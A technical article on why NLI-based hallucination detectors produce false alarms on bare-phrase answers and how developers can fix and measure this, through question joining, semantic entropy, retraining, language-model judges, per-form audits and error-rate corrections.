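Rewriting a short answer can change its meaning. A developer can avoid that risk by leaving the answer alone and instead changing the checker's input, retraining the checker or using a different one.

### Joining the question to the answer

The simplest change is to put the question in front of the answer, so that the classifier reads "What is the capital of France? Paris". This needs no rewriter and cannot alter the answer. The result may depend on whether the question goes in the premise or the hypothesis. Faujdar and Kadvani added it to the premise, and their detector still rejected "Queen Margrethe II" and "two". Chen, Choi and Durrett put it in the hypothesis, which worked less well than rewriting the question and answer as a statement.

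Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put the question in both texts. Their method, semantic entropy, uses an NLI classifier to compare a language model's answers with one another instead of with evidence. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
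3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of a group.

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. A high value suggests the model is guessing.

In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1).

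| How the classifier treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" | Group probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| As different answers | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 |
| As the same answer | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |

The model is equally likely to answer Paris in both rows, but the entropy almost triples if the classifier fails to match the bare name with the short sentence. The entropy is then as high as for a model that answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% and "London" 10%. A detector that flags anything above 0.5 would wrongly flag a correct answer.

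Kuhn and colleagues point out that "Paris." does not entail "The capital of France is Paris." because it is not a declarative sentence, but does in the context of the question. They therefore join the question to each answer before passing the two texts to a DeBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI. On 300 hand-labelled generated answers, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. These figures are for the joined form only, so they do not show how much the question helped. They also do not separate missed matches, which raise the entropy, from wrong merges, which lower it.

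### Missed matches and wrong merges

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, provide a way to separate the two errors. They collected 131 questions answerable in a word or two, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and had GPT-4o-mini answer each 100 times. A person then sorted the answers by meaning. For some questions, all 100 answers meant the same thing, so any pair that a method treated as different was a missed match.

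| Grouping method | Pairs wrongly kept apart when all answers meant the same |
|---|---|
| NLI classifier without the question | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the question | 20% |
| Embeddings (five variants) | 20% to 40% |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. On questions with several different answers, the NLI classifier agreed with the person on 85% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 84%.

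These results suggest that a classifier can often match answers without the question. The same classifier might have done even better with the question, but the comparison does not include that test. In their main experiments, McCabe and colleagues told the models to reply in a complete sentence. If GPT-4o-mini received the same instruction here, the classifier rarely had to compare bare phrases.

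Wrong merges were a problem in Chejarla (2026), *Anchor and Check*. Eight open-weight models answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from NQ-Open, which has real search questions without passages. One version of each detector treated two answers as equal only if their text matched, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. The other version also treated answers as equal if they entailed each other, given the question. Adding this entailment test lowered the AUROC of every detector based on agreement between answers by 1.1 to 2.6 points. For semantic entropy with five samples, the AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.808.

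Chejarla then read 200 of the 9,812 pairs the classifier had merged. Of these, 175 were acceptable (such as "yale" and "yale university"), nine were debatable and 16 (8%) were clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong merges joined different names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi". If a model gives each of those two answers half the time, the entropy is 0.69 when they are counted separately and zero when they are merged, so the detector would miss the model's uncertainty.

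Putting the question before both answers may make such merges more likely, because the two texts then share every word except the answer. McCoy and colleagues found that NLI classifiers tend to predict entailment when two texts share words. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The loss may also be specific to Chejarla's set-up. The classifier was small because a larger model was too slow for 297,463 pairs of answers. One person judged the merges, and the audit did not look for missed matches. The prompt asked for the answer on its own line, which probably left few pairs like "Paris" and "It's Paris" for entailment to match. Simple text matching may be enough when answers follow a fixed format, but it would do worse on free-form replies.

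Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model makes consistently, even when the answers are grouped perfectly. When a model in Chejarla's test got a TriviaQA question wrong, a second sample from it gave the same wrong answer 46% of the time. A model from another family gave that answer 22% of the time. Across the study's six datasets, mixing samples from two models raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 1.7 to 4.0 points. The method also doesn't check answers against a source, so low entropy shows only that a model is consistent.

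*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the NLI classifier with embeddings. The method embeds each answer together with its question, because "London" alone is ambiguous, and then groups nearby embeddings. It had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, though most margins were small. With Llama-2-7B, for example, it scored 0.801 on TriviaQA against 0.784 for entailment grouping, but 0.868 against 0.878 on a set of arithmetic problems. Each of these scores has a reported uncertainty of 0.02 or 0.03.

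Unlike entailment grouping, the embedding method also needs two settings, which Raveendran and colleagues tuned on labelled answers for each combination. As they describe it, the program puts all the answers in one group only if their embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise looks for at least two groups. A model that only answers "Paris" or "It's Paris" could therefore get a positive entropy, which is the error that grouping by meaning should prevent.

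### Making the question part of the task

Joining two texts leaves the classifier to work out what the question is for. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) redefines the task so that the checker receives a premise, a hypothesis and a question, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis with respect to that question. "Jack is working in the park" contradicts "Jack is sleeping in the park", but for the question "Where is Jack?" the right label is entailment.

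They used GPT-4o to convert four existing datasets into 21,655 test items. The table shows the average balanced accuracy of five GPT and Gemini models, each prompted with a few worked examples.

| Source dataset | Texts compared | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Two invented scenes | 69.2% | 54.6% |
| RobustQA | Two retrieved documents | 64.8% | 57.8% |
| RAGTruth | Source passages and a model's answer | 72.6% | 67.8% |
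| FactScore | A Wikipedia biography and a model's biography | 79.8% | 59.5% |

Giving the checker the question helped most on FactScore, where each pair of biographies comes with 28 questions on average and the right label varies from question to question. A checker without the question can give only one label per pair. Even if it always chose the more common label for that pair, its balanced accuracy would be 75%.

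Including the question added only about five points on RAGTruth, which is closest to ordinary hallucination detection. Canby and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the whole answer already addresses the question. Including the question might help more when the answer is a bare name, which restates none of the question, but the benchmark doesn't test this because all its hypotheses are longer texts.

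In one variant, a model answered the question from each text separately, then compared the two short answers without access to the question or the texts. This averaged 73.6% on FactScore, about six points lower than judging everything together. For the question "Who won the track meet?", one text might yield "Charlotte" and the other "The only girl in the class", and the two phrases alone do not show that they refer to the same person. Mistakes in extracting the answers could also explain part of the gap.

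The highest score on any dataset was 82.6%, by Gemini 1.5 Pro on FactScore. Some of the remaining error probably comes from wrong labels. When the researchers checked 51 FactScore items by hand, they agreed with 84.3% of the labels. With so few items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 92%, so it is unclear how close the best score is to the ceiling set by the labels. On RobustQA, they agreed with 94% of the labels they checked, but the best score was only 68.1%. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

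Restricting the check to one question can also make the checker miss errors in other parts of the answer. If a user asks where Jack is and the system replies "Jack is sleeping in the park", a query-conditioned checker should accept the reply even if, according to the evidence, he is working in the park. A bare answer such as "the park" contains no other claim that could be wrong, but for longer answers a developer would also need an ordinary check of the whole text.

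### Retraining the classifier

If bare phrases cause errors because they are rare in NLI training data, training on question-answering data should help. Chen, Choi and Durrett tried an early version of this in 2021 in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* They ran a question-answering model on the training part of Natural Questions, which had 191,022 examples after filtering. They rewrote each answer as a statement and labelled it entailed if the answer was correct and not entailed otherwise. This gave them a training set, NQ-NLI, without new human labels. They mixed it with an equal number of pairs from MultiNLI.

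To test the result, they ranked answers from five datasets by confidence and scored the top fifth. Ranking by the question-answering model's own confidence gave an F1 of 81.6. Combining that confidence with the retrained classifier's entailment probability raised the F1 to 87.1. The retrained classifier alone did about as well as the question-answering model's confidence, while classifiers trained only on MultiNLI or FEVER did worse.

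The automatic labels are flawed for hallucination detection because a right answer is labeled "entailed" even when the evidence does not support it. Such pairs could teach the classifier to accept unsupported answers. The hypotheses were also full statements, so the experiment does not show whether training on bare answers would work.

A more recent test comes from SciHal 2025, a competition on checking claims from a scientific research assistant against the abstracts it cited. *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) compares several methods, with about 3,600 labelled claims for training. It reports weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, weighted by how common the label is.

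| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, already trained on NLI, then fine-tuned | 0.58 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 0.57 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned | 0.35 |
| Similarity scores and NLI probabilities in a trained classifier | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted with the question and examples | 0.45 |

The DeBERTa model came fourth in the competition with a score of 0.58. A version of it had scored 0.75 on 360 claims held back from the training data. Harder test items probably explain at least part of the drop. Much of the training data consisted of claims on which an expert and a language model had agreed, whereas the test set included more disputed ones. A developer who tests a retrained detector only on claims like those it was trained on may overestimate how well it performs.

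After retraining, the model still flagged 28 of the 134 supported claims in the held-back set and accepted 46 of the 226 unsupported ones. It accepted claims that the abstracts neither supported nor contradicted more often (33%) than claims they contradicted (12%).

Most SciHal claims are full sentences, so a developer who wants fewer false alarms on names and numbers would need labelled examples of those. The supported and unsupported examples should be similar in length, or the classifier can learn to judge by length, as the model fine-tuned on HaluEval may have done.

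### Combining entailment with another signal

The score behind Faujdar and Kadvani's best result on HaluEval's questions is

0.4 × (1 − P(entailment)) + 0.6 × similarity

where similarity compares the embeddings of the passage and the answer. As with word overlap in the same study, *more* similarity counts as a sign of hallucination. The invented scores below show how this affects different kinds of answer.

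| Answer | 1 − P(entailment) | Similarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name that NLI rejects | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Fluent fabrication that NLI accepts | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Wrong name | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Correct sentence copied from the passage | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the combination corrects both errors in the first two rows, but it accepts the wrong name and flags the copied sentence, cases NLI alone would get right. HaluEval has few cases like these last two because of its length gap, but a system that quotes its sources or gives wrong names could produce many.

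The weights also varied a lot between tasks. The NLI score got a weight of 0.9 on dialogue, where the AUROC rose from 0.713 to 0.749, and 0.3 on summaries, where the combination made no clear difference. A developer would have to tune the weights on labelled data from the application. At SciHal, a trained classifier that combined similarity with NLI probabilities did worse than a fine-tuned NLI model. The question-answering model's confidence in Chen, Choi and Durrett's test is a more promising score to combine with NLI, because it does not count closeness to the evidence against an answer.

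### Fact-checking models and language-model judges

Some small checkers are trained on pairs of documents and claims instead of pairs of sentences. They handle longer evidence better, but a bare phrase is still a poor claim to give them. HHEM-2.1-Open, which doesn't take the question as input, did no better than chance on answers from DROP, which are often numbers. MiniCheck was the best of the entailment models in Cattan and colleagues' test, where it received each short answer with a question. No published test appears to compare such a checker's results on the same answers with and without their questions.

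A language-model judge can receive the evidence, question and answer as labelled parts of a prompt, so it has the information to turn "1887" into a claim without a separate rewriting step. The balance of errors still differs greatly between judges. GPT-4 had a much higher rate of misses than of false alarms in Lei and colleagues' test, while gpt-6-sol showed the reverse in Liu and colleagues' test on other data.

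Giving a judge the question does not make up for a weak model or missing evidence. In Galimzianova and colleagues' error analysis, Qwen3 8B misclassified 43.4% of claims, mostly by confusing entailment with contradiction. The prompt included the question but only two abstracts per claim, and some claims cite five, so the prompt may have left out the supporting text.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors, including semantic entropy, under the same conditions on 17 datasets, several with short answers. A detector's effectiveness depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers, especially for detectors that ask a model how confident it is. The labels come from GPT-4o-mini and mostly reflect whether an answer agrees with a reference, so they measure correctness more than support. Still, a detector that does well on long answers may not be the best choice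 for short ones.

### Cost, data and new errors

The five remedies differ in what they require and in the errors they are likely to introduce.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Labelled data | Likely new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the question to the answer | Almost none for an evidence check; several more answers per question for semantic entropy | None | Treating similar names as the same answer |
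| Make the question part of the task | One language model call per answer, or a newly trained classifier | A few examples for a prompt, many more for training | Accepting errors that the question does not ask about |
| Retrain the classifier | Training, but nothing extra per answer | Thousands of items | Learning shortcuts such as answer length |
| Add a similarity score | About 5% slower on a laptop | Enough to set the weights | Flagging quotations and accepting wrong names |
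| Use a judge or fact-checking model | Varies widely with the model | None, or a few examples | More misses or more false alarms, depending on the model |

Prices for the last row range from about 3 cents per 1,000 responses for the cheapest decision model in Liu and colleagues' comparison to about 4 dollars for gpt-6-sol. Chejarla paid 35 cents per 1,000 questions to draw five samples each for semantic entropy, compared with 7 cents for a single answer each. The two studies used texts of different lengths, so their prices are only roughly comparable.

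A developer can save money by sending the judge only the answers that a small classifier has flagged, but the judge may then clear more invented answers than correct ones. On HaluEval, Faujdar and Kadvani's NLI detector flagged about 710 of 2,000 answers, of which about 95 were correct. If a judge with GPT-4's error rates from Lei and colleagues' test (6% false alarms and 28% misses) re-examined all the flagged answers, and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, it would clear about 89 correct answers and about 170 invented ones.

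Sending the judge only the short flagged answers would work much better on this dataset. By Friel and Sanyal's figures, only about 50 of the invented answers have fewer than 25 characters, so the judge would wrongly clear about 14 of them at most. If all the false alarms were on short answers, it would still clear about 89 correct ones. The benefit would be smaller in an application where wrong answers are often short too.

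## Measuring the error and setting thresholds

No published benchmark reports false alarm rates for bare phrases, so developers have to measure them in their own detectors. A few hundred hand-labelled outputs are enough for a first estimate.

### An audit by form

1. Sort the hypotheses into full sentences, names, numbers and other phrases.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Have a person decide whether the evidence supports each item. This person should see the question or heading that the item belongs to, but not the detector's score.
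4. Run the detector at its usual threshold. For each form, count the false alarms among the supported items and the misses among the unsupported ones.

An invented audit might look like this:

| Form | False alarms among supported items | Misses among unsupported items |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 12 of 150 (8%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Name | 24 of 80 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Number | 35 of 70 (50%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
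| Other phrase | 21 of 50 (42%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

The overall false alarm rate is 26%, which is far too high for sentences and far too low for numbers.

The sample has to include items that the detector passed. A developer who labels only flagged items can calculate the share of flags that are wrong, but not the share of supported items that the detector flags. Unsupported phrases may also be rare. If 5% of phrases are unsupported, a developer has to label about 2,000 to find 100 of them. Replacing correct names with other names from the same evidence creates more unsupported phrases, but these may be easier or harder to catch than real errors, so their results need a separate row.

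The person labelling also needs to know whether to judge factual correctness or support from a reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers from three language models as factually correct or not. They then gave the language model GPT-5-mini the same answers with short reference answers. When its instructions defined a hallucination as anything the reference does not support, it flagged 255 of the 499 correct answers and missed 15 of the 401 incorrect ones. When they limited the definition to contradictions and false details, it flagged 58 correct answers and missed 66 incorrect ones. If a detector checks whether a reference supports an answer, the labels should mark unsupported answers as unsupported, even when they are true.

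An audit needs a rule for refusals because studies count them differently. Valjakka and colleagues count "I am not sure" as free of hallucination, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. An audit can avoid choosing between the two by listing refusals separately.

### Scoring the same claim in two forms

The audit shows where the errors are but not whether the form of the claim causes them. For example, numbers might produce more false alarms than sentences because checking them more often requires counting. A paired test removes this difference by scoring each claim twice against the same evidence, once as a phrase and once as a full sentence. Someone should check the rewritten sentences before they are scored, so that rewriting errors are not counted as classifier errors.

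Suppose a developer rewrites the 200 supported phrases from the invented audit and gets these results:

| | Flagged as a sentence | Passed as a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a phrase | 10 | 70 |
| Passed as a phrase | 6 | 114 |

The false alarm rate is 80/200 = 40% for phrases and 16/200 = 8% for sentences. Only the 76 claims with different verdicts in the two forms provide evidence about the effect of form. If form made no difference, about half of them would be flagged only as phrases. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

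(70 − 6)² / (70 + 6) = 64² / 76 ≈ 54

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so 54 is very strong evidence of a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 25 to 39 percentage points. With fewer than about 25 differing verdicts, an exact version of the test is safer.

The developer should then repeat the test on unsupported claims, because rewriting may increase misses. For example, if the rewriter turns the wrong answer "Mike Pence" into a true sentence about the vice president, the detector no longer flags the error. If rewriting lowers false alarms by 32 points but raises misses by 30 points, the detector has mostly become more lenient.

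### What happens when answers get shorter

Valjakka and colleagues used a paired design to test the effect of extra detail. They took 140 answers that two people had both labelled free of hallucination and had a language model cut each one to its core. The model could delete words but not add or change any. Two extractions failed a human check, which left 138 pairs. The median length fell from 51 words to 12.

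Under the stricter definition, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Shortening removed flags from 45 answers and added flags to four. If shortening had no effect, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be below one in a billion (exact McNemar test).

The result depends on what the judge was shown. It was told to compare the answer with the reference answer and to use no outside knowledge. The instructions do not mention the question, so it is unclear whether the judge saw it. In one case, the reference is "Melbourne" and the original answer adds that the city is the capital of Victoria. The reference does not support that detail, so the flag is a false alarm only if the standard is factual correctness. Cutting such details removes content that the reference does not support.

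The experiment therefore helps to separate the effect of shortness from that of missing context. If short answers were hard to confirm merely because they were short, cutting the median length by three quarters should have increased the flags. But 12 words are enough for a complete statement, so the shortened answers usually kept the context that a bare phrase such as "1887" lacks. The references were also often bare names, so even a one-word answer could match them. Matching two names is a different task from using an NLI classifier to compare a name with a whole passage.

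A developer can test both explanations by scoring four versions of each claim. The invented evidence here is that a museum opened in 1887.

| | Full statement | No statement |
|---|---|---|
| Short | "The museum opened in 1887" | "1887" |
| Longer | "The museum opened in 1887, a year in the late nineteenth century" | "1887, a year in the late nineteenth century" |

If the errors come from short length, the classifier should do better on the longer phrase than on the short one. If they occur because a phrase doesn't state anything, the classifier should do badly on both phrases and well on both sentences.

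### A baseline that only measures length

Every audit should include a baseline that scores answers only by their length. On HaluEval, this baseline beats an NLI classifier because the invented answers are much longer. Length is a weaker signal in *The Illusion of Progress*, where the models weren't asked to invent answers, but it is still competitive with several established detectors. The table gives average AUROCs across the datasets for models that had seen a few example answers.

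| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states vary between answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |

For Mistral, average length beat every detector in the table except semantic entropy. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of its success may come from length.

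Length is not always a flaw in the data, however, because wordiness itself seems to lead to errors. When the researchers asked for long answers instead of concise ones, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%. Among the long answers, correct and incorrect ones had practically the same average length, so the length baseline could not separate them.

Detectors don't necessarily rely on response length, even when length is strongly linked to hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. The detectors in that study showed no consistent dependence on length.

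The developer needs to compute the length baseline separately for names and for sentences. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of model answers about chest X-rays, reports an AUROC for length of 0.782 across all questions, but only 0.449, slightly worse than guessing, for narrowly targeted questions. In a mixed set of names and sentences, most of the AUROC for length could likewise come from telling names and sentences apart. Among names alone, it should be close to 0.5. If it is much higher, the supported and unsupported names differ in length, and the developer needs a better sample before trusting the detector's own AUROC.

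### What false alarms do to a reported rate

Teams often use a detector to estimate how much of a system's output is unsupported. Let π be the true share, *a* the false alarm rate and *m* the miss rate. The detector flags the unsupported items it does not miss, plus its false alarms:

reported = (1 − *m*)π + *a*(1 − π)

Suppose that π is 5% and *m* is 20%. With the false alarm rates from the invented paired test, the detector reports

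- phrases: 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 42%;
- sentences: 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.95 = 11.6%.

A system could therefore appear to hallucinate almost four times as often just because it gives short answers. About 90% of the flags on phrases and 66% of those on sentences would be false alarms.

Solving the equation for π gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 under the name of the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

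π = (reported − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *m*)

For phrases this is 0.02/0.40, and for sentences 0.036/0.72. Both equal 5%.

The correction is exact only when *a* and *m* are known exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that comes from estimating them. With *r* for the reported rate, *n* for the number of outputs, and *S* and *U* for the numbers of labelled supported and unsupported items, the variance of the estimate is

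[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − π)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*S* + π²*m*(1 − *m*)/*U*] / (1 − *a* − *m*)²

With 10,000 outputs, 200 labelled supported items and 100 unsupported ones, the 95% margin is about 5 percentage points for sentences and 16 for phrases. An estimate of 5% with a 16-point margin is too imprecise to be useful. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so labelling more supported items would help most, but reducing the margin for phrases to 5 points would take about 2,900 of them.

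Labelling a random sample of 300 phrases and counting the unsupported ones would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points without a detector. Correcting a detector's estimate for its error rates is worthwhile when the detector is accurate or those rates are already well known.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends PPI++ for most cases, a method that combines labels with detector output. It starts with the share of unsupported items in a labelled sample, then adds λ times the difference between the detector's rate on all outputs and its rate on that sample. The weight λ shrinks as the detector gets worse. In the invented example, λ would be about 0.33 for sentences and 0.08 for phrases, so the estimate for phrases would depend almost entirely on the labels.

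### When the correction misleads

A small value of 1 − *a* − *m* magnifies every error in the measured rates. When it is zero, the detector flags supported and unsupported items equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

Error rates measured on one kind of output can also be wrong for another. If a developer applies the 8% false alarm rate for sentences to a batch of phrases with a reported rate of 42%, the corrected figure is (0.42 − 0.08)/0.72 = 47%, although the true rate is 5%. Applying the rate for phrases to sentences gives −71%, which is easier to recognize as a mistake because a rate can't be negative.

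Fiedler found a real case of this kind when comparing two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Corrections that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers. For one of them, 1 − *a* − *m* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

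*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes such an assumption when it uses the correction to estimate how often two reviews of a paper raise similar points. None of its labelled pairs has two human reviewers, so it assumes that the judge's error rates also hold for those pairs, and calls this "plausible but untested".

An error rate measured per claim cannot correct a rate measured per response, because one response may contain many claims. For this reason, *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines an automated judge of transaction agents, treats its own corrected figures as rough illustrations. In one case the judge reported no defects, but it caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns, so that result gives almost no information about how many defects there were.

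### A separate threshold for phrases

If supported phrases get higher scores than supported sentences, a higher threshold for phrases can prevent false alarms. This works only if the detector tends to score unsupported phrases higher than supported ones. The table shows two invented detectors that use 1 − P(entailment) as the score.

| Threshold for phrases | Detector A: false alarms | Detector A: misses | Detector B: false alarms | Detector B: misses |
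|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 12% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 4% | 60% | 10% | 90% |

Raising detector A's threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 removes 28 points of false alarms and adds 5 points of misses. Detector B gives supported and unsupported phrases the same distribution of scores, so raising its threshold adds a point of misses for every point of false alarms it removes. Its AUROC on phrases is 0.5, and no threshold can help. It is therefore worth checking the AUROC within each form before tuning a threshold.

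Valjakka and colleagues' results show that threshold tuning may achieve little. They ran an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, using the short reference as the premise and the model's answer as the hypothesis. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 94% of the factually correct answers and missed 1% of the incorrect ones. Even at the best threshold, 0.99, which they chose on the test answers, it flagged 37% of the correct answers and missed 30% of the incorrect ones. Many correct answers contained details missing from the reference, which changing the threshold cannot supply.

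A threshold for phrases also needs enough unsupported phrases to tune on. Faujdar and Kadvani tuned their detector on 1,000 question-answering items. If Friel and Sanyal's length figures hold for those items, only about 25 would be short invented answers, too few to set a reliable separate threshold. With enough labels, a developer can set a limit on false alarms, such as 10%, and choose the lowest threshold for each form that meets it. The final error rates should come from items not used to choose the thresholds. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, recommends publishing the calibration method and the rule for combining scores along with a detector's results.

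### Allowing the detector to give no verdict

Some phrases should not get a verdict at all. A detector can return "cannot be judged" in three situations:

- there is no question, heading or field name to complete the claim;
- a rewritten sentence fails its checks;
- the audit shows that scores for this form do not separate supported from unsupported items.

This output, unlike the neutral label, means the detector has no usable claim or no reliable score. These items should not count as either supported or unsupported, and they can go to a person or to a language-model judge that receives the question.

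A detector looks more accurate if it skips the hardest items, so a fair comparison uses the same items for both detectors and includes the number each one skipped. Skipped items also make a reported rate less certain. If a detector flags 90 of 1,000 outputs and gives no verdict on 200, the rate is 11% of the outputs it judged. For all 1,000, the rate could be from 9% to 29%, even before any correction for false alarms and misses.
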